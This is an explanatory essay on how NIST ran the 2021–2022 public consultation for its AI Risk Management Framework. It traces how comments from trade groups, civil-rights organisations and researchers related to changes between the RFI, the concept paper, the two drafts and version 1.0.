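# The public consultation behind NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

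## How NIST ran the consultation

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, works on measurement, testing and technical standards. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot penalise anyone for ignoring the framework.

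NIST wrote the framework in public over eighteen months. It began with a request for information, then invited comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. Companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups, government offices and private individuals submitted comments. NIST posted these comments and its own successive texts, so readers can compare what people asked for with what NIST wrote next.

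### The mandate

Congress ordered the framework in section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section required NIST's director to work with other public and private organisations to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI systems within two years, and to update it periodically.

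Congress set six conditions for the framework. It must offer standards, guidelines and practices for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and mitigating their risks. It must establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including explainability, safety, privacy, fairness and bias. It must provide case studies of its use, align with international standards "as appropriate", and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practice. It must not require anyone to use particular technology products or services.

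Congress had therefore already settled some of what commenters later asked for. For example, it had required the framework to be voluntary before any trade association asked NIST to keep it that way.

The AI RMF would have no legal force, but NIST's earlier work gave organisations reason to take it seriously. NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework was also voluntary, and in 2017 a presidential order required federal agencies to use it. NIST named that document and its Privacy Framework as models for the AI RMF, and wrote in its Federal Register notice (2021) that it wanted an approach "likely to be widely adopted". Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the agency's AI work, said in Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) that drafts based on stakeholders' input could win more users.

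Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote in their *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* that NIST could "shape global standards", and urged it not to weaken the proposal. The framework could also be used in law. A bill in Congress has since proposed that NIST write standards for federal agencies' AI that are consistent with the framework.

### What the framework contains

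NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. The first explains how to think about risk, which NIST defines as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It also describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and reliability.

The second part contains the Core, a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for. NIST groups these outcomes under four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other three depend on. Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the risks that arise there. Measure covers analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the specific outcomes.

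Under the framework's Map function, the category on establishing and understanding an AI system's context includes a subcategory on risk tolerance. To meet it, an organisation determines and documents how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals. A hospital buying software that sorts emergency patients could do this by writing down what rate of missed emergencies would make it withdraw the software. NIST leaves that rate to the hospital and to whatever laws and sector rules apply, so two hospitals could follow the same subcategory and reach different decisions about the same product.

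The second part also describes Profiles, which apply the Core to one sector, technology or use. The concept paper had another component, implementation tiers, which NIST later dropped.

### The rounds of comment

| Text | Published | Comments due | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 19 August 2021, extended to 15 September | 19–21 October 2021 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | None of its own |
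| Initial draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 29–31 March 2022 |
| Second draft and partial Playbook | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 18–19 October 2022 |

A request for information (RFI) is a published notice in which a US agency asks for public input before it drafts anything. NIST first allowed three weeks for replies to its RFI, then extended the deadline to 15 September after stakeholders asked for more time. The formal notice of the extension, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), came out on 24 August, five days after the original deadline. NIST allowed about six weeks for comments on the concept paper and on each of the two drafts.

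Most of the RFI concerned existing practice. NIST asked what made AI risks hard to manage, how organisations defined trustworthiness, and how far they handled AI risk together with cybersecurity, privacy and safety. It also asked which standards and tools they used and how regulatory reporting requirements related to them. It listed the characteristics and principles it already had in mind and asked whether important ones were missing. Another question covered inclusiveness and designing AI to reduce harm to individuals, groups and society. NIST also invited comment on eight proposed attributes for the framework, such as plain language and adaptability to organisations of any size.

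Participants discussed the replies at the first workshop, which lasted three days and covered the need for a framework, the measurement of trustworthiness, and the structure of the document (NIST, 2021). Moderators came from organisations including Microsoft, Google, Brookings and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. NIST also circulated a draft taxonomy of AI risk dated 15 October.

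In December, NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an eight-page outline with six questions for reviewers. It asked whether the approach was "generally on the right track", whether NIST had described the scope and audience appropriately, whether it had framed the risks appropriately, whether the structure would let users manage AI risks, whether the proposed functions would do so, and what was missing. Reviewers had little detail to work on. The table illustrating the Core listed twelve sample categories across the four functions, but its column for subcategories was empty. It was easier to argue about the framework's design at this stage than at any other, but there was little particular wording to argue about.

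NIST released the initial draft in March 2022, promising in its announcement that feedback received by 29 April "will be incorporated into a second draft". The law firm Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) lists questions including whether the draft covered AI risks with the right specificity for different uses, and whether it was flexible enough to remain useful as the technology changed. The second workshop took place a month before the deadline, so participants could hear the discussion and still submit comments. NIST set aside the workshop's third day for harmful bias, on which it had just issued a separate publication.

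NIST asked for general feedback on the second draft of its framework, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and kept its specific questions for the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory. It asked whether the Playbook was useful alongside the framework, whether organisations of different sizes could act on it, and how NIST might present it better. The Playbook then covered only the Govern and Map functions, so commenters had to judge Measure and Manage from the framework's text alone. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), a NIST spokesperson said comments on this early version would help the agency complete the rest.

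NIST held the third workshop nearly three weeks after written comments closed. The published programme included a panel on what a Profile is and a conversation with NIST's team titled "What We Heard and What We Hope to Hear" (NIST, 2022). Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, moderated the conversation.

NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023, about three and a half weeks after the two-year mark in the statute. The first complete Playbook followed on 30 March. NIST expects to review the framework, with formal input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

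### Who answered

NIST addressed the RFI to industry, civil society, academia, standards bodies and every level of government, including tribal and foreign governments. By October 2021 it had received 106 responses.

NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has 90 entries, including a second listing for the Association for Computing Machinery's policy committee. Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI commented, as did trade groups for insurers, carmakers, app developers and the recording industry. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Germany's federal information security office also commented, and more than twenty people wrote under their own names.

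NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has 76 entries, fewer than the list for the initial draft. About thirty of the commenters had also written on the initial draft. Those who were not on the earlier list include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions. NIST had already written out the functions, categories and subcategories in full when these four groups commented on the second draft, though they may have taken part in other ways, at a workshop or in an earlier round.

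At the launch, NIST said it had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations "on draft versions of the framework". The lists for the two drafts contain 166 entries, and the RFI responses bring the total to 272. Comments on the concept paper must account for part of the difference, and comments on the Playbook may account for more, but NIST gave no breakdown with its total. The figure of 400 is best read as a count of submissions rather than participants, since many organisations wrote several times.

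### How NIST handled the comments

NIST promised in the RFI to publish all relevant comments received by the deadline, and reserved the right to publish them unedited and in full. It then prepared a thematic summary of the responses for the October workshop. This is the only summary of comments in NIST's record of the framework's development (NIST, 2021).

NIST does not appear to have published replies to individual comments. Its pages for the two drafts list the commenters' names and their letters without replies. An agency that issues a binding rule after public comment generally has to respond to the significant points raised, but NIST had no such duty because it was writing voluntary guidance. On its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which invites people to take part, NIST states that it "has considered all suggestions" and that the response helped shape its work at each step. Commenters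 cannot learn from these statements whether NIST accepted a particular proposal or why it rejected one.

Commenters had to work out from the next draft what NIST had done with their comments. In its letter on the initial draft, ITI thanked NIST for considering its views on the concept paper and then repeated some of them. In its letter on the second draft, ITI acknowledged that NIST had taken up some of its earlier feedback and asked, for the third time, for more on what happens after an AI system goes into use, including its eventual retirement. The published record does not show whether NIST had rejected the request, postponed it, or thought the existing text sufficient.

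### When a change counts as a response

Without replies, the link between a letter and a revision usually has to be inferred. Some inferences are much stronger than others, so the comparisons in the following sections use three grades of evidence.

A change is *credited* when NIST attributes it to feedback. It is *matched* when the new text corresponds to an identifiable request that NIST received before making the revision. The match is stronger when the shared wording is closer and more unusual. A change is *later* when the only evidence is that someone raised the subject and NIST then changed the text.

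In the concept paper, NIST wrote that it had based its list of the framework's attributes on feedback from the RFI and the workshop. Comparison with the RFI only partly supports this, because much of the list was already there. In the RFI, NIST had wanted language that senior executives and people outside the AI profession could understand. In the concept paper, it added government officials and the leaders of non-governmental organisations to that audience, and asked that the framework help organisations communicate AI risks to customers and the public. NIST credited feedback for the list as a whole and did not identify who had asked for these additions.

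In the concept paper, NIST added "cost-effective" to the attribute that began "risk-based, outcome-focused" in the RFI. NIST had already used the word elsewhere in the RFI, before anyone had commented, so the addition does not show a concession to business. A revision therefore has to be checked against the statute and everything NIST had already written before it can be matched to a comment.

Commenters' accounts are weaker evidence than NIST's. Sheh, Geappen and Dietman, who had responded to both the RFI and the concept paper, found it "very encouraging" that the second draft and the Playbook incorporated feedback "from us, and other commenters". They could easily recognise their own suggestions, but could hardly know whether NIST had acted on their letter, on someone else's, or on a view its staff already held.

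The letters are also an incomplete record of what NIST heard. In version 1.0, the agency mentions discussions at public forums and "many small group meetings" as well as the written comments. A change with no matching letter may still have been requested in a meeting with no public transcript.

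## The case for a flexible, voluntary framework tied to existing standards

ITI and the US Chamber of Commerce, a federation of American businesses, supported NIST's plan. They wanted guidance that companies could adapt to very different products and that used the vocabulary of existing international standards.

ITI (2021) pointed out that methods for measuring and comparing AI systems were still immature, whereas NIST had built its Cybersecurity Framework on standards that reflected decades of experience. ITI expected detailed technical requirements to slow adoption and raise barriers to entry. It preferred that NIST focus on outcomes, such as whether a model's results discriminate, and leave companies free to choose their methods.

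ITI also argued that risk depends on use. The same type of neural network can help a drone avoid collisions or help an operator identify and watch particular groups of people. A rule about the algorithm would treat both uses alike, so ITI asked NIST to consider where a company deploys a system, how the company trained it, and what the product is for.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) stressed that many companies use AI to improve their own operations, with little risk to individuals. It recommended a "risk triage", in which an organisation sorts its uses of AI into low and high risk and sets up different processes for each. It also warned that if a rule forced a company to reveal details of its training data and algorithm, attackers could copy the model more easily.

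The two groups evidently shared some text. Both used almost identical sentences to ask NIST to address situations where nobody can measure a risk. They also used very similar passages to recommend policy prototyping, in which companies and others test a draft policy before its release. Their letters are therefore weaker evidence of wide agreement than two letters written separately would be.

ITI wanted NIST to add inclusiveness to its principles, while the Chamber wanted it to concentrate for the time being on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination. The Chamber also objected to NIST listing "avoiding" as a possible response to a risk, arguing that no technology can be free of risk, but NIST kept the term. Risk managers normally use it to mean deciding not to start or continue a risky activity, and ITI (2022) listed it among the ordinary practices of cybersecurity.

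### The definition of AI

In the initial draft, NIST defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". Loan software that applies rules written by people would fall outside this definition because it doesn't learn from data.

NIST replaced the definition in its second draft, in August 2022. The new one described an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by generating outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence real or virtual environments. The loan software fits this description. NIST said it had adapted the wording from a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology.

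The Chamber had asked NIST in 2021 to harmonise its terms with published definitions, since global companies faced different ones from the European Commission, the UK's data protection regulator and Congress. ITI had suggested ISO/IEC 22989 as a starting point that year, and in April 2022 it asked NIST to align its terminology with the standard. The revision therefore matches a request for alignment, although ITI had not objected to the definition itself. NIST also had its own reason for the change, because the National AI Initiative Act already defined AI in nearly the OECD's words.

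In version 1.0, NIST removed "human-defined" from the phrase about objectives. The definition no longer requires that people set the goals a system pursues.

### International standards

ITI's most detailed request concerned ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management then still in draft. In 2021 ITI called the draft worth tracking, and by April 2022 it wanted NIST to use the standard and refer to it in the body of the framework. Otherwise, companies operating in several countries would have to reconcile two vocabularies for the same work, and ITI warned that governments would also find the framework harder to apply.

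In its letter on the second draft, ITI acknowledged that NIST did not want to build unfinished standards into the framework, but replied that ISO/IEC 23894 had reached its final draft and was due in January 2023, the same month as version 1.0 of the framework. ITI asked for a mapping between the two documents if NIST still would not adopt the standard's terms, and supplied an outline. In the outline, for example, the framework's Measure function corresponded to the standard's cycle of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, and Manage corresponded to its "risk treatment".

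The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) asked NIST to explain explicitly how the framework related to ISO/IEC 23894 and two other standards, but did not ask it to adopt those standards' terms.

NIST kept its own four functions. In version 1.0, it promised to keep aligning the framework with applicable international standards, and it published a crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894 at the same time. This matches ITI's fallback request more closely than its main one. Congress had required alignment "as appropriate", so NIST would have had to consider alignment even without any letter from industry.

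Both groups also wanted the framework to fit companies' existing risk processes. The Chamber gave the example of banks, which already follow supervisors' guidance on model risk. Avanade, a technology consultancy, warned in its notes on the initial draft that a company's risk register usually records risks to the company, so staff who add AI to it may overlook harm to other people. In the second draft, NIST still recommended that organisations make AI part of their broader risk management, but it also described the framework as a way to manage risks to society.

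### Voluntary status

Congress had made the framework voluntary, but companies could still influence how closely it would resemble a rule in practice. Much of their argument about flexibility concerned that question.

Industry respondents supported an approach that NIST had already proposed. The Federal Register notice that opened the consultation used the phrases "catalog of outcomes" and "one-size-fits-all requirements". In its reply to the RFI, BlackBerry, which sells security software, favoured a "catalog of outcomes" over one-size-fits-all requirements. The Chamber likewise argued that a "one-size-fits-all and prescriptive framework" would suit AI badly. When NIST's concept paper proposed "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" in place of "one-size-fits-all requirements" that December, it was repeating the notice's language rather than adopting industry's.

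Another sentence in the concept paper is more likely to have come from industry. The Chamber had written that a voluntary framework built on consensus could protect "trust at the heart of AI-driven systems and business models", leave room for innovation, and change as the technology did. NIST repeated the sentence with only small changes, and it does not appear in the RFI, although NIST and the Chamber may both have drawn on an earlier document. The sentence restated an approach NIST had already chosen, so even direct copying would show little influence on policy.

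NIST stated the framework's limits most firmly in the initial draft, writing that the AI RMF was not a checklist and that nobody should use it "in any way to certify an AI system". In the corresponding part of the second draft, it dropped the remark about certification and wrote that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism". It added that the framework was "law- and regulation-agnostic", meaning organisations could use it under any legal regime.

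The Chamber had asked in May 2022 for a disclaimer to that effect. NIST had used the phrase since the RFI, but only in its list of the framework's attributes, so the only change that matches the Chamber's request is the phrase's more prominent placement. The Chamber wanted the disclaimer because it feared readers would take the draft's mention of auditing to mean an outside audit. It asked NIST to state that companies could audit themselves. NIST did not add that statement to the second draft's main text, but it did write that internal experts could take part in regular assessments if they had not been front-line developers of the system. It also recommended independent review as a check on bias and conflicts of interest.

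NIST added "pro-innovation" to the attributes in the second draft. Both trade groups discussed innovation throughout their letters, but neither had asked for this word in its comments on the initial draft, and NIST had already listed fostering innovation among its aims in the RFI. The addition therefore counts only as a later change on the scale set out earlier. In the summary of version 1.0, NIST called the framework "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic".

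ITI also asked NIST to add an outcome under Govern about deciding which AI systems to cover. It thought that applying the framework to every system would be a burden because companies use AI so widely. Companies can already leave systems out when guidance is voluntary, but an explicit outcome would have let them do so and still present themselves as following the framework in full.

### Implementation tiers and the place of Govern

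NIST made two structural changes that might look like concessions to business. The evidence for that reading is thin in both cases.

NIST proposed implementation tiers in its concept paper to help organisations judge whether their processes and resources were sufficient for the risks they faced. Its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks already had tiers. NIST left them out of the initial draft without giving a reason and offered to restore them if stakeholders found them helpful, but it never did.

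The Chamber told NIST in 2021 that examples of maturity models might be useful. Like tiers, these models rank organisations by how developed their processes are. Companies might still have had reason to dislike tiers, since customers or regulators could treat them as grades. Neither the Chamber nor ITI asked NIST to restore the tiers when commenting on the initial draft.

Profiles served part of the same purpose. In NIST's second draft, an organisation could describe its present practice in a Current Profile and its goal in a Target Profile, then use the difference to estimate the staff and money it needed. A company could therefore measure its progress against its own goal, without a common scale that others could use to rank it.

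The other change was to the order of the functions. NIST had listed Govern last in the concept paper and the initial draft. It said in the concept paper that governance could have come first, but that placing it last would emphasise that the work continues throughout a system's life. In the second draft, NIST moved Govern to the front and advised most users to put its outcomes in place before starting on Map.

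In 2021, ITI had asked NIST to leave governance out of the first version of the framework, which it thought would be long enough already, and to put it in a roadmap for later work. By April 2022, ITI was proposing additions to the Govern function and a separate function for responding to incidents. In their comments on the initial draft, neither ITI nor the Chamber asked for Govern to come first. NIST may have moved it there on its own reasoning, since it had already written in the initial draft that users could take the functions in any order only if "a governance structure is in place".

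Avanade thought the second draft still left too much open. It suggested that NIST recommend an order for the functions and let organisations adjust it. This would have given new users more direction while keeping the framework voluntary.

### Systems bought from others

Many organisations buy AI systems instead of building their own. An employer that licenses software to rank job applicants may not know what data the vendor used or how it tested for errors. In the initial draft, NIST put all the outcomes on this subject in one category under Govern, which called for policies on third-party software and data.

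ITI asked for more attention to these buyers in the Profiles, because they may not understand how well an off-the-shelf model performs or be able to audit it. In the second draft, NIST kept the third-party risk category under Govern and added others under Map and Manage. The employer would now also have to identify the risks of its licensed software and monitor them regularly. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) praised NIST for addressing third-party risk in every function. This slightly overstated the change, because NIST had not added a category for it under Measure.

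Companies also wanted NIST to say who is responsible when one firm builds a general-purpose model and another deploys it. The Chamber argued that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should meet the requirements for such systems. ITI argued that the firm deploying a general-purpose model largely decides what it does, so NIST should not assume that the developer can determine its effects.

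One commenter on the second draft proposed a paragraph contrasting the risk perspective of a developer "who makes AI software available, such as pre-trained models" with that of the firm deploying the model. The paragraph ended by making the deployer responsible for the trustworthiness of the system in use. NIST put the contrast into version 1.0 almost word for word, but replaced the ending with a statement that all the actors involved "share responsibilities" for a trustworthy system. The Chamber had asked for a statement of shared responsibility, and NIST had used similar language in the second draft.

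### Risks that are hard to measure

ITI had more visible success on measurement. In April 2022 it asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk high, arguing that missing data should not be a reason to halt a technology. NIST left this out of the second draft. ITI repeated the request in September, and NIST included the point in version 1.0 with an important change.

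ITI had written that the inability to measure risk "does not imply that an AI system poses high or infinite risk". NIST wrote that it does not imply "either a high or low risk". ITI's wording addressed critics who assume that an unmeasured system is dangerous, while NIST's also applies to developers who assume that it is safe.

NIST used another of ITI's phrases in the same part of the document, "the current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods", omitting only the word "industry" before "consensus". It also added a passage on comparing AI with human performance. ITI had wanted this because manual processes also have biases and errors, and a company that ignores these flaws may reject an AI system that would do better. NIST accepted the need for a baseline but warned that one is hard to establish, since AI systems and people perform tasks differently.

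These matches are among the closest in the record, but some proposals from outside industry were also matched closely. The Berkeley researchers had proposed that organisations' efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and NIST used those exact words in version 1.0.

### Which risks to deal with

The Berkeley researchers' main objection to the second draft concerned triage, which the companies had argued for. In the initial draft, NIST asked organisations to choose ways of measuring the "enumerated risks", meaning those they had listed, and to plan responses to them. In the second draft, it narrowed both outcomes, Measure 1.1 and Manage 1.3, to "the most significant risks".

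NIST also added a warning that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because failures will still occur and the attempt can make "risk triage impractical". In 2021 the Chamber had asked NIST to aim to mitigate risk rather than eliminate it, and had recommended triage. The warning matches that request in substance and uses the same fairly distinctive term, "triage". The narrower outcomes are harder to trace. Neither the Chamber nor ITI had proposed the phrase "most significant risks" in its letter on the initial draft.

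Companies had a reasonable case for setting priorities. A lender that tries to study all forty risks it lists in a credit model in equal depth may neglect the few that could cause serious harm. The Berkeley group accepted that organisations should give priority to the highest risks, and it praised NIST's advice to stop development in the most dangerous cases. It objected to leaving the other risks without a decision. The lender might reasonably accept or monitor thirty of its forty risks, but it should decide to do so. Some lesser risks might also be easy to fix together. The researchers asked NIST to refer to "identified risks" in both outcomes.

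Another difficulty with Measure 1.1 in NIST's second draft is that organisations had to decide which risks were most significant before measuring them, using what they had learned under Map. They could easily leave out a risk that looked small only because nobody had studied it. NIST partly guarded against this by asking organisations to document the risks they would not measure. Avanade raised the related problem that several of NIST's categories cannot be measured in the same way, which makes them hard to rank against one another.

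NIST changed both outcomes again in version 1.0. Measure 1.1 now covers the risks enumerated under Map, "starting with the most significant", so significance determines the order of measurement and no longer limits which risks are measured. That gives the Berkeley group most of what it wanted while keeping the prioritisation companies needed. In Manage 1.3, however, NIST asks for planned responses only to risks "deemed high priority". An organisation that follows both outcomes would measure its worst risks first and then the rest, but could leave the lesser ones without a planned response.

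### Voluntary guidance in state law

States have since given the framework some legal weight. Colorado's 2024 AI Act provided a defence for companies that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised risk management framework, including the AI RMF, which it named. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

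Neither legislature made the AI RMF compulsory, since a company could rely on a different framework. But a company that wants the defence has to show that it complied, and NIST wrote the AI RMF as a set of outcomes that each organisation could select and interpret for itself. The flexibility that ITI and the Chamber valued makes the framework easier to adopt but leaves a company less certain that a court would agree it had complied.

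## The case for putting fairness and affected people at the centre

Companies wanted flexibility, but that leaves each organisation to decide which risks matter. Civil rights groups and some academics expected that organisations would put their own losses first, so they asked NIST to treat AI risk as harm to individuals and society before harm to the firm, and to give the people harmed some say.

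Color Of Change (2021), a group that campaigns for racial justice, made this case in its reply to the RFI. It gave the example of a biracial patient with kidney disease. American patients became eligible for a transplant when their estimated kidney function fell below 20, and the formula used to estimate it gave higher results for Black patients. This patient's score was 17 if his doctors entered him as White and 21 if they entered him as Black. They entered him as Black, so he did not qualify. A hospital that recorded only risks to itself could easily have missed this risk to a patient.

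The doctors could have used the other figure, so the group concluded that letting people override an algorithm gives too little protection. It also argued that complaints come too late, since most people never learn that an algorithm judged them. It therefore wanted companies to test for bias before deployment and to suspend any system that discriminates until they fix it. It wanted federal auditors to do the checking, because companies that hire their own auditors may misreport the results.

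Color Of Change said the industry's argument over whether developers or users should be liable was a distraction. In its example of hiring software, the developer tests the product and warns the vendor, and the vendor tests it again against a neutral standard. The employer then compares the people it interviews with the people who applied. Because the framework was voluntary, NIST could only describe testing, independence and redress as outcomes organisations should aim for, not require them.

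In *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough. The US Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, had recruited the seven as reviewers. They argued that organisations buy automated decision systems to work faster, while protecting other people costs money and slows the work. They compared AI with food and medicines, which consumers cannot inspect for themselves.

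The reviewers proposed a scale of "integrity levels". Systems that put lives at risk would face the strictest requirements, followed by systems in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing. They also suggested that if NIST could not require particular tasks, it could at least ask organisations to reveal which conditions they had met. NIST adopted neither idea. The reviewers also wanted the definition of AI to cover automated decision systems, whatever technique they used. The second draft's definition, which NIST adapted from international standards, is broad enough to cover many of these systems but does not mention them.

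Other groups had made similar arguments in 2021 about NIST's separate paper on bias in AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2021) objected to an approach that ignored context, especially in financial services and criminal justice, where anti-discrimination law matters most. FedScoop reported on a letter from 34 organisations, including the NAACP, many concerned with housing and consumer credit. Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance said AI risk analysis should work "hand in hand with discrimination risk analysis". These comments show what NIST had heard about bias, but they did not ask for particular wording in the AI RMF.

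### Risks to the company and risks to everyone else

In its initial draft, NIST advised organisations to make AI part of enterprise risk management, the process by which a company tracks threats to its business. Avanade had warned that this could lead staff to overlook harm to other people. Companies also use a risk register to decide which problems to spend money on, and Avanade predicted in its notes on the draft that they would protect their own assets and processes before users or the public.

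Avanade gave the example of a loan algorithm that rejects people from one zip code more often than people elsewhere with nearly identical finances. It considered this a flaw that needed fixing, but not a risk to the lender. A lender that ranked flaws by their threat to the business might therefore give this one low priority.

NIST softened its advice in one part of the second draft, writing that organisations "may find it valuable" to include the framework in enterprise risk management, but kept the firmer "should" in another. Avanade then suggested that companies build AI risk management into their AI development process and connect it only loosely to wider risk management. In version 1.0, NIST dropped the softer sentence and wrote that AI risk management "should be integrated and incorporated into broader enterprise risk management".

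NIST had a good argument for its position. The ACM reviewers, who wanted much stronger protection for the public, had also asked NIST to align the framework with others so that organisations could manage AI risks alongside their other risks. From the second draft on, NIST also listed individuals, communities, society and the planet among those that could be harmed. A company that uses this list will record more kinds of harm, but it still decides which ones to spend money on reducing.

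### From three classes to seven characteristics

In the initial draft, NIST sorted the properties of trustworthy AI into three classes.

| Class in the initial draft | Properties | Place in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or "ML security" | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | Explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; safe; part of "fair – with harmful bias managed" |
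| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Fair – with harmful bias managed; accountable and transparent |

NIST defined technical characteristics as factors that designers and developers directly control and can measure against standard criteria. Socio-technical characteristics depended on how people used and perceived a system, so measuring them took human judgement. Guiding principles were broader social norms and values. NIST had separated fairness, accountability and transparency from the other properties since the RFI.

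The classes affected what organisations would measure. Under Measure, NIST listed accuracy, privacy, safety, bias and other characteristics to evaluate, but none of the three principles. A bank could have met that outcome by testing its loan model for statistical bias without asking whether its lending was fair.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, had already shown why fairness needs more than a statistical test. Its *Response to NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* pointed out that many measures of fairness are incompatible. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 80 and 60, so the groups' approval rates would be unequal. To approve 70 in each, it would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in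 the second who would not. The think tank wanted NIST to recommend measures for different contexts, but NIST left the choice of measure to each organisation.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found the initial draft's treatment of AI's characteristics comprehensive but its vocabulary for discussing harm inadequate. Its *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework* (2022) also identified a contradiction. NIST had written that some risks can be positive and that risk and trustworthiness are "inversely related", but a beneficial risk need not make a system less trustworthy. Avanade objected to the same phrase because a driverless car carries more inherent risk and therefore has to be more trustworthy. NIST removed the phrase from the second draft, which is consistent with both objections.

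In the second draft, NIST also replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics, which put fairness alongside safety and security. Under it, trustworthy AI is valid and reliable, safe, fair with bias managed, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced.

Avanade had suggested something close to this. It wrote that mitigating bias was a "pursuit" and that the corresponding characteristic was fairness, although it called fairness a guiding principle in its next note. The promotion of fairness to a characteristic matches the first note. Neither Avanade nor the Bipartisan Policy Center had asked NIST to abolish the classes.

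Avanade also wanted NIST to distinguish security, the ability to prevent misuse and attack, from resilience, the ability to keep operating through a failure or attack. NIST had treated them as one property in the initial draft. In the second draft, it called them "related but distinct characteristics" and defined each, but kept them under one heading and treated resilience as part of security.

Avanade had argued that privacy was an outcome and not a characteristic, because people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private itself. NIST responded with the term "privacy-enhanced". Avanade wrote that this "sounds like a marketing slogan" and proposed "privacy-protecting" or "privacy-respecting" instead. Avanade evidently had some influence on definitions, but NIST kept "privacy-enhanced" in version 1.0.

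NIST kept the seven characteristics in version 1.0 and moved fairness from third place to last, though the order does not appear to be a ranking. In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" is the base because the other characteristics depend on it, and "accountable and transparent" is a vertical box beside the rest because it relates to all of them. NIST also wrote that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which makes it harder for a company to offset unfairness with good security.

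The outcomes under Measure changed more slowly. In the second draft, NIST had identified systemic and human bias as well as "computational bias", which arises in data and algorithms, but asked organisations to evaluate only the computational kind. In version 1.0 it broadened the outcome to "fairness and bias", but dropped the word "regularly" and limited the evaluation to issues that the organisation had identified under Map. An organisation that identifies issues poorly will therefore have less to evaluate.

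Two other revisions weakened the text. In the initial draft, NIST wrote that operators and their organisations "should be answerable and held accountable" for what their systems do. In the second draft, it replaced that sentence with text about the shared responsibility of everyone involved. In version 1.0, it added that measures to increase transparency and accountability should take account of their cost to the organisation and its need to protect proprietary information.

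NIST also qualified a statement about inequality. In the second draft, it wrote that AI systems "can amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable outcomes". Amazon Web Services asked it to point out that AI can have positive impacts "with proper controls". In version 1.0, NIST wrote that systems can worsen inequitable outcomes "without proper controls" and can mitigate them "with proper controls". The shared phrase makes the change a fairly close match to Amazon's request. NIST kept the warning but presented inequitable outcomes as a problem that good management can solve.

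### The role of affected people

In the concept paper, NIST described people who might be harmed as an audience and a "key motivating factor". The ACM reviewers wanted these people to help identify risks as well. In the initial draft, NIST wrote that ideally every stakeholder group, including people whom AI might affect, would take part in risk management or be represented in it. Urban Institute staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022), praised NIST for dealing well with many of the points they had made at a listening session on the concept paper.

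Avanade noticed that NIST still tended to write about "users" and "consumers", terms that exclude a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car. NIST defined affected individuals and communities in the second draft and noted that they do not necessarily interact with an AI system, but gave them only a "consultative role".

In its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the ACLU objected to that word and asked NIST to treat these communities as "key decision-makers". It pointed out that training data often comes from marginalised communities, and wanted guidance on informed consent and on when companies should pay for data. It also warned that an organisation's explanation of its own AI decisions can mislead, and said people should therefore be able to opt out without penalty, correct false information and contest the result.

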